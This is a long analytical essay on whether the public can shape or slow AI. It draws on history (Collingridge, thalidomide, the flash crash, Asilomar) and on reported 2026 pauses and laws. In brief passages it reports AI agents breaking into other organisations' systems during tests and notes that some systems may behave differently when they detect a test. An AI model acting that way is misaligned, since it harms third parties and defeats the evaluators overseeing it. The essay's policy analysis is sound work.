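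Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. The team also includes Kapoor and Narayanan, whose view that AI will change the world slowly fits the result. Newer models have appeared since. Anthropic's own tests were more favourable, at least for single decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

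Still, the agents' failures were probably too serious for reviewer bias to explain. The agents succeeded at engineering, which is what the share of merged code measures, but failed to recognise good results and abandon bad approaches. A developer that removed people from those steps today would probably get faster but worse research.

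## Can people shape a technology that moves faster than they can follow?

AI developers can improve their systems before most people have caught up with the previous version, and they do much of this work out of public view. People who want a say in the result will often have to make decisions about a technology they don't fully understand. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, examined this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

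### Collingridge's dilemma

People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers and legislators could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or leaded petrol. People now know these effects well, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things too. Collingridge called this dependence *entrenchment*.

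*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why people learn about a technology's harms so late. The effects become evident only as people deploy the technology widely and build it into their social and economic lives. That growth also entrenches the technology, so it becomes harder to change while people wait for more evidence.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions they can easily correct, which he called *corrigible*, rather than rely on better forecasting to solve the problem. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and undo it at little expense. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he distrusted projects that take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital or depend on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing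 and the American space shuttle. A city that needs more electricity, for example, could order one huge power station that takes ten years to build, or a series of small ones. With small stations, it can stop building if it needs less power than it expected, but it gives up the savings that come with size.

This advice helps people who can't keep pace, because Collingridge thought they could judge flexibility from the technology itself, without predicting its effects. Someone who knows no reactor physics can still ask how long a power station takes to build and how much it would cost to abandon.

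Croy objected that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring cars for air pollution. He therefore recommended developing several versions of a technology, some of them easy to correct. Croy is right that Collingridge's rule doesn't determine how much to spend. But as he also points out, people are rarely completely ignorant. In 1990 they could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car.

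Collingridge wanted interest groups to share power and each to have a veto, but Genus and Stirling note that he did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects, or how they could gain influence. Vetoes can also favour an entrenched technology, since its manufacturers would have one too.

### When the law falls behind

In their book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Marchant, Allenby and Herkert call the legal version of this difficulty the *pacing problem*. They think science and technology have sped up while legal and ethical oversight has slowed down. The chapter "The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law" distinguishes problems covered by outdated rules from problems that nobody meaningfully oversees.

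An outdated rule governed email in the United States. Storage was expensive in 1986, so Congress assumed that people had abandoned any message left on a provider's server for more than 180 days, and let the police read it without a warrant. Electronic cigarettes reached American shops in about 2007 and went without oversight for years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to block imports as unapproved drug products, but the courts ruled in 2010 that it had to treat e-cigarettes as tobacco. The FDA's rule bringing them under tobacco law took effect in August 2016, and two years later about one in five high-school students was using them.

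The policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) attributes the gap partly to a social cause, that citizens quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, and partly to a political one, that government has become increasingly dysfunctional. If the political cause matters most, better-run legislatures could close much of the gap without slowing the technology. The social cause fits badly with the absorption argument, except for products such as leaded petrol that people can use without learning anything.

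### Noticing, judging and enforcing in time

People can shape a technology without fully understanding it if they notice a problem, judge whether it is serious, and enforce a decision before the technology becomes entrenched. Different people can take each step. Parents may notice that a medicine makes their children ill, scientists can judge the evidence, and inspectors can remove the medicine from shops.

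The time people have to judge and enforce depends on how fast the technology spreads. Suppose a product harms one user in 10,000, doctors recognise the pattern after 50 cases, and the product is too entrenched to change once it has 50 million users. Doctors will have seen 50 cases when it has about 500,000 users, and that number has to double between six and seven times to reach 50 million. If it doubles every six months, people have about 40 months to act. If it doubles every month, they have less than seven, and an agency that needs 18 months will be too late.

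If manufacturers had to report injuries, and doctors therefore recognised the pattern after 10 cases, people would have about nine months in the fast case. That would help, but the agency would still be too late. If the harm takes ten years to develop, as a cancer might, the product could be entrenched before anyone falls ill.

### What each remedy asks of people who lag behind

Legislators can require developers to prove that a product is safe before selling it, so that the public does not have to discover any harm itself. The public still has to decide what counts as proof, pay officials who can recognise it, and accept that some useful products will arrive late. The officials also need to be able to stop sales, which is much harder for software that anyone can copy.

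Liability demands less foresight, because a court can judge the harm after it has happened. But victims have to trace the harm to a particular firm, and with leaded petrol nobody could say whose car had poisoned which child. Even when the cause is clear, liability can be slow. The American Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but the largest cigarette companies did not settle with the states until 1998. Liability also gives firms too little reason to prevent a disaster bigger than they can pay for. If a firm worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only $100 million because it can't lose more than it is worth.

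Governments can also control what goes into a technology. Nuclear inspectors can count uranium and centrifuges without settling every argument about a country's intentions. This works when there are few suppliers and the amount of material is a good guide to the danger. For AI, lawmakers have set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, an estimate Cunningham and colleagues used, then after two years a developer needs only a ninth as much computing to train a model of the same ability. A threshold that nobody updates will soon exclude models it was meant to cover.

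Most people rely on experts to act for them, and have to choose and supervise those experts without being able to judge their work. The experts may be too close to the industry. America's aviation authority, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Genus and Stirling describe how Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, came to set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The lead industry funded his laboratory. People who can't check an expert's conclusions can at least ask who pays the expert and whether rival experts can see the same data. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a side, but he thought unequal funding and secrecy made the debate unfair.

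People can also agree on a rule while they have time to think, and have a machine or an official apply it when they don't. They need to choose a measurable warning sign that appears early enough to act on, and accept false alarms.

### Medicines that have to wait

Under a 1938 American law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the manufacturer applied unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the evidence incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. It had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials.

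In October 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug works, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Previously, a drug went on sale if the official reviewing it did nothing. Now the manufacturer loses money when the official is slow, so the official can take the time to understand the drug.

Most patients can't evaluate a clinical trial, but they don't have to, because the FDA does so before a company can sell the drug. Patients have still shaped the approval process. In October 1988, AIDS activists blockaded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new treatments. Some had taught themselves how trials work, and in 1992 the agency introduced faster approval for drugs against serious diseases.

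Drug licensing misses some harms. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of finding no injuries (0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74). Patients can also die while a useful drug waits for approval.

The drug approval system would be harder to apply to AI. A drug company gains little from using its own unapproved drugs, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Developers can also change a model every few weeks, while a drug stays the same after approval.

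### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. A fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 of them, worth 1.9 billion dollars, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Traders who were changing their holdings, rather than just trading in and out, had together sold about 80,000 contracts by then and bought only about 50,000.

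At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange filled no orders (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). The contract was at its lowest price of the day when trading paused. After trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so its stopping does not explain the recovery in prices. That and the timing make it more likely that the pause helped. Slides from an SEC (2010) meeting also date the rebound to the pause. The exchange said, in a response reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), that the pause had given traders time to provide badly needed buy orders. But the exchange had designed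 the mechanism and had an interest in praising it. Low prices might have attracted buyers anyway, and a single episode can't rule that out. The pause also applied only to the futures contract, and many individual shares collapsed just afterwards, some trading for a cent.

Hardly anyone understood the 2010 flash crash while it was happening. Officials published preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings after 147, according to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Most people could not have analysed the market during the five-second trading pause, and much of the response must have come from other programs. People had some control because engineers and exchange officials had decided beforehand when trading should stop.

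In June 2010, before the full report came out, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved five-minute pauses in trading large companies' shares when their price moved 10% within five minutes. Its chair said in October that the report reaffirmed the importance of such steps (ThinkAdvisor, 2010). An official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. From 2013 regulators replaced the five-minute pauses with limits that block trades too far from recent prices. On 24 August 2015 these limits halted trading nearly 1,300 times, while some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, so regulators had to adjust the rules again.

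Automatic limits suit markets because a price is a single number that everyone can see, and a short pause does little harm. AI has no comparable number, and a pause can't take back a model that people have already copied.

### Rivals who refuse the limits

Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge saw competition as an obstacle to correcting a technology, because rivals concentrate on perfecting one design and stop exploring others. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, makes a broader objection. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015) he argued that people have much less choice over technology in the long run than they seem to have from day to day. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that technology only opens the door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us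 through". In his account, a group can ignore a new technology until a rival gains an advantage from it, and then has to adopt it or lose resources to the rival.

Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms and most foreign contact for about two centuries. In 1853 the American naval commander Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to open the country to trade. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn Western industry. Historians dispute how far Japan gave up guns, since farmers kept many to scare animals off their crops. But the rulers' wider policy of isolation ended when a stronger power arrived.

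Dafoe's other example is British electricity. Local power systems suited Britain's tradition of local democracy but cost too much. He dates the switch to a national grid to the Second World War, but Parliament created the grid in 1926, so cost had already forced much of the change in peacetime.

The objection is stronger for fast technologies, where a rule that would matter little in a slow industry could decide who leads. Suppose a rule reduces a group's annual growth rate by a tenth, while its rival ignores the rule. After ten years, the rival is about 3% ahead if it grows by 3% a year, 26% ahead if it grows by 30% a year, and 67% ahead if it doubles every year.

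Dotson (2015) replies that citizens' belief that a technology is unavoidable is a barrier to democratic control. People who expect to lose don't try to influence the outcome, which makes them more likely to lose. Dafoe answered a similar criticism in the 80,000 Hours interview. He does not want to give people who hope to shape history a naive idea of what is possible, because they will waste their efforts on changes the system resists. Both points seem right, but it is hard to tell which one applies in a given situation.

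Dafoe thinks individual decisions matter at a small scale, and that military competition has declined a lot. He also thinks some safety inventions could come early. For instance, engineers could have designed the seatbelt before the car. But he doubts that people can often choose a better technological path, because they would have to find two workable paths and foresee where each leads.

Competition undermines a limit most easily when rivals can escape it, gain a lot by doing so, and use what they gain against the people who comply. Drug licensing has survived because every company that wants to sell to American patients faces the same test, and a company that sells untested pills elsewhere gains no power over the United States. Rules for restaurants and housing are safe from competition for similar reasons. Limits on military technology are much more vulnerable, as they were for the atomic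 bomb, and so are limits on AI if a developer can use it to improve its own research or to attack others.

### What AI law lets a slower public decide

As of October 2026, the main laws on the most capable AI models mostly require developers to disclose information. None requires them to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a new drug.

| Law | Start | What developers face | What the public can decide through it |
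|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Documentation for all; risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable | Whether a model stays on the market |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports | How to respond to reported dangers |
| Texas, HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | Bans on AI intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime | Which purposes are unacceptable |
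| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | How to respond to reported dangers |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers three years and eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is quick for legislation but slow compared with the technology.

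A European amending law that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The same law bans AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. People who cannot keep pace with the technology can judge that ban much more easily than a safety plan, because they can recognise the harm without knowing how the software works.

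The European rules for general-purpose models largely exclude models that a developer uses only internally. California's law does cover internal use, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found in it. But the fine for a violation is at most 1 million dollars, less than half an hour of OpenAI's revenue at its 2025 rate of more than 20 billion dollars a year. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would equal about eleven days of revenue.

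New York developers have to register from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in October. State laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Californians can learn that something has gone wrong, but they would need another law to take a dangerous model off the market.

### Using AI to keep up

People who cannot keep up with AI could use AI systems to help them follow it. A legislator could ask one to summarise a 200-page safety report, compare it with the developer's earlier promises and list questions for a hearing. This would help people judge the technology faster, but it would not speed up enforcement. If an agency takes eighteen months to act and spends six of them reading evidence, an AI system that read the evidence instantly would still leave twelve months of public consultation, drafting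 and court challenges.

People also have to know whether the helper is right. One approach is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides and let a person judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges had not read. The AI debaters had the text and could quote passages, which a program checked for accuracy. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The judges succeeded partly because they could trust the quotations, but few disputes about AI safety can be settled by checking a quotation. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind used AI judges and found mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no extra text to draw on.

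People can also test a helper on questions whose answers they already know. If it answers 300 in a row correctly, they can be about 95% confident that it errs less than 1% of the time on similar questions. But the most important questions may be unlike any with known answers, and some systems may behave differently when they detect a test.

Using a second AI assistant to check the first works only if they make different mistakes. If each overlooks one flaw in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same flaw only one time in a hundred. If they run on the same model, both may miss it almost one time in ten. A regulator that uses a company's own assistant to examine that company's model has this problem, and also depends on the company it is supposed to check. The company may also be using a newer model that the regulator can't get.

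## Can people slow a technology to a pace they can follow?

A regulator who can't judge a new AI system in two weeks might be able to in a year. People who lag behind a technology can therefore try to slow it instead of trying to catch up.

Slowing a technology means putting more time between steps in its development. This takes less knowledge than steering it, which means changing what its makers build or who may use it. Someone who can't tell a safe reactor design from a dangerous one can't reliably choose the safe one, but can still refuse to let anyone build either for two years.

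A lasting slowdown helps people keep up with a technology more than a single pause does. Suppose a safety agency needs eighteen months to write a rule, and manufacturers release a new version every six months. If the manufacturers pause for eighteen months and then resume their old pace, the agency finishes one rule in time, but its next rule again arrives three versions late. If they instead release a version every two years, the agency can finish each rule before the next version comes out.

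Slowing a technology helps only if people use the extra time. They may need it to find out how the technology works, to test it for harms that appear late, or to agree on a rule. Developers can do much of the research and testing themselves, but they can't agree on a rule on the public's behalf.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares learning about dangerous AI from the models of that time to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the best time to slow down is late, when the danger is close enough to study, but that is also when competitors have the most to gain by continuing.

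### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and put it into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack phoned him to object, and Berg put the experiment off. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique simple enough for many laboratories to use.

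In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and on those that would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, to consider setting guidelines. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

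In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. It began to relax them within three years, as evidence grew that the weakened bacteria posed little danger, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

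Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. Many depended on the NIH, which could withdraw their grants. Nobody lost a market by waiting, because the first company built on the technique, Genentech, was not founded until April 1976. Researchers could also tell in advance whether an experiment was on the list, and they had plenty of other experiments to do. The rules came under strain once researchers were competing for a valuable result. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified.

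Scientists made nearly all of these decisions, and they kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the Asilomar agenda. But the slow pace gave some outsiders a chance to take part. When Harvard planned a secure laboratory for the work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, the city council imposed a moratorium of its own. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a local businessman, to question scientists on both sides. In early 1977 the board recommended letting the research proceed with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. After a few months of evidence, the residents could judge the precautions without being able to design the experiments.

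Nobody is known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA research in those years. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may always have been small. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

### Technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, lists many cases of restraint, including the recombinant DNA moratorium, human cloning, fracking and nuclear energy. She argues that people regularly slow valuable technologies out of caution, and that this caution is often excessive. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

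AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects such cases more systematically. It includes a case only if somebody expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also from AI Impacts, draws lessons from three cases that researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied.

The first is geoengineering. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could stop global warming for 1 to 10 billion dollars a year, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), and would be worth at least tens of billions a year to a large country. Large countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. But most climate scientists oppose that research, and environmental groups campaign against the experiments, so the risks remain uncertain. Individual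 scientists can strongly influence such a taboo on research. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold in two years.

Safety oversight raised the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold. Companies then built fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for COVID until several vaccines already had approval.

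In all three cases, limits on use also slowed development. In the earlier equation, nuclear power had a large *b* because its progress depended on people building plants. AI has a larger *a*, so limits on its sale would slow frontier development less. AI Impacts is very uncertain about how far limits on deployment would hold back dangerous AI.

AI Impacts' biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone was really tempted by the technologies. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company can't charge for, whereas AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. AI Impacts adds that inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear plant under construction but may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine. Controls that usually work may also not be enough if a single powerful system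 can endanger the whole world.

The project also searches for technologies that people resisted, so it can show that restraint happens but not how often it succeeds.

### Arguments for and against slowing AI

Grace wrote her essay because she believed people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. She argues that coordination doesn't always need a treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it is bad for them, and if developers understood that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, many would avoid building it for the same reason. She also thinks regulators need much less understanding to slow a broad field than to speed up one part of it. This is encouraging for people who lag behind, but slowing a whole field can also delay its safer designs, as happened with nuclear power.

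The usual objection to slowing down is that a less careful country or company will then build the technology first. Grace examines this with a simple game. Two players each own ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build powerful AI. A player who builds it alone takes the other's ten units. But if either player builds it, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs each player *D*.

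| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1 − pD | −1 + 10(1 − p) − pD |
| You wait | −10(1 − p) − pD | 0 |

Grace sets *p* at 50% and *D* at 10. If the other player builds, building gives −6 and waiting gives −10. If the other player waits, building gives −1 and waiting gives 0. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, so the outcome is stable if both build or both wait.

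If your rival waits, you should also wait when *p* is greater than 9/(10 + *D*). That threshold is 45% with Grace's numbers, but under 1% if a catastrophe costs 1,000 units. If your rival builds, you should build whenever *p* is below 90%, however large *D* is, because waiting doesn't prevent the catastrophe. So people who agree that AI could be disastrous can still disagree about slowing down if they have different expectations about what their rivals will do.

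The game leaves out that a careful builder might make catastrophe less likely. Grace's other models include this possibility, and in some of them a player should put everything into safety even while the rival races, because the rival can use the safety results.

A leader can also slow down a little without its rivals' agreement and stay ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a rule delayed each new generation of American models by 90 days and Chinese developers ignored it, a twelve-month lead would last about four generations. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does and that the United States has other ways to slow China. Rivals who ignore a limit don't always benefit, either.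 Russia and China approved COVID vaccines before Western countries did, but AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that those vaccines were less effective.

**Verification.** An agreement to slow down will do little if companies can break it unnoticed. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that when one developer's model fails tests for dangerous abilities, the others should pause related work too. The developers would need to trust the tests and each other's reports. Amodei would address this by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. This is a good idea, but thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators full access, partly to protect their trade secrets.

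Slowing AI would delay its benefits, and some people would die waiting. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Grace replies that developers could still build narrower systems for medicine. Even if they could not, a delay might be worth it. If AI would save ten million lives a year, a year's delay would lose ten million lives, or one in 800 of the people alive today. Counting only those people, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by more than one in 800. If AI would prevent nearly all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, the threshold rises to about one in 130. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely enough to settle the question this way, but the calculation shows that a small reduction in risk can justify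 a long delay, as long as the delay actually reduces the risk.

### Who slowed AI in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the commitment in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had in effect adopted the rule from Grace's game that a player should build if its rival does.

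Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June, according to a later statement by Amodei quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

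Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed that companies give evaluators access, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first of these, since some coordination between competitors may be illegal without government support.

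In September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In April, Grace (2026) had asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why coordination should be so hard when four of the people racing to build AI called it a huge and imminent risk. The September endorsements partly answer that question, because the developers quickly agreed in public but did not agree on a common limit. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as the obstacles.

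Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Later in September, after another security failure, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models. It said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported.

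The American government did not require any of this. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. A few days earlier, after Trump met the Chinese president Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI with China. The channel could give both governments earlier warning, but neither agreed to develop AI more slowly.

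Anthropic and OpenAI made new proposals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says developers need to steer and to slow down enough to steer safely. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, while smaller research projects continued. The company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

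Anthropic also introduced a waiting period of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Unlike a postponement, a waiting period limits speed, because if every model must wait 14 days before helping to build the next, at most 26 generations a year can build on one another. With 60 to 90 days, the limit is between four and six. Frontier models still arrive months apart, so a 14-day wait hardly constrains anyone now, but it would matter if AI could build its successors within days. During the wait, a company can still use its older models.

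OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed to limit the gap between AI and people. A company would have to show that it had guarded against the risks at one level of ability before moving to the next, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. Such a rule would delay more advanced models until people understood the current ones. The absorption argument rests on the assumption that this happens anyway. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently. Perplexity may also miss skills that a model gains in training after it has learned to predict text. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what governments would do, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

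Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic also kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

| 2026 | What slowed | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Release of Mythos | About four months | Anthropic |
| August | Some of OpenAI's training | Two weeks | OpenAI |
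| August | Anthropic's riskier training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| September | Training and evaluation of most of OpenAI's capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in its safeguards | OpenAI |
| October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | OpenAI |
| November | Main training of the next Claude | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

### Insiders or outsiders?

In each of these cases, the company that built the model decided when to stop, what to keep running and when to resume. Outsiders had some influence, since journalists, independent investigators and departing employees made the risks hard to ignore, but none of them could have ordered or prolonged a pause.

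The biologists of 1974 were also insiders, but they asked for rules from a public agency that could withdraw their funding, and they had the rules within two years. Cambridge's council could stop Harvard's work while the city's residents decided. Americans have no comparable power over a company that trains AI models with its own money, and a pause of two or six weeks is too short for a legislature to act.

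Amodei agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough. He wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Some critics distrust a law that the leading company has helped to design. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that such rules would let established developers shut out newcomers, and that Amodei had no plan for keeping regulators in line, according to Freedom Bunker. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is how companies capture regulators, which he says they usually do slowly and out of public view. His point is reasonable, but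 a company can argue for a rule in public and still benefit from having written it.

Outsiders can't easily check even the pauses that companies announce. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. The statement to investors makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay, since a false one would carry legal risks. But Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to start training. Evaluators with an employee's access could at least see whether it keeps to its own conditions, and tell the public if it does not.

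## Does gradual change keep people in control, and does abrupt change remove it?

Anthropic wanted to slow AI so that safety work could catch up, and OpenAI wanted people to understand each level of ability before developers moved to the next. People often keep control when change is gradual and lose it when change is abrupt, and both proposals rely on this. But people can also lose control slowly, and a few people can direct a change that surprises everyone else.

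### How to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one

Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability a *takeoff*. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A slow takeoff would give people time to found new institutions, but in a fast one they could at most carry out plans they already had.

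Cotton-Barratt and Ord also go by the clock, but they count a takeoff of several months as fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different measure in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% growth a year, so even a slow takeoff by his definition would be the fastest growth the world has ever seen.

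He counts doublings because of how they have shortened over history. His blog post *Hyperbolic growth* gives rough estimates that the doubling of world output that ended in the year 1000 took about 1,000 years, the one that ended in 1860 took 100, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. No doubling in his full list was less than a third as long as the one before it. Recent doublings have taken 20 years or more, so a jump straight to a one-year doubling would break the pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, who searched earlier centuries for AI Impacts, discusses one near-exception, in which world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. It doesn't strictly count, because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

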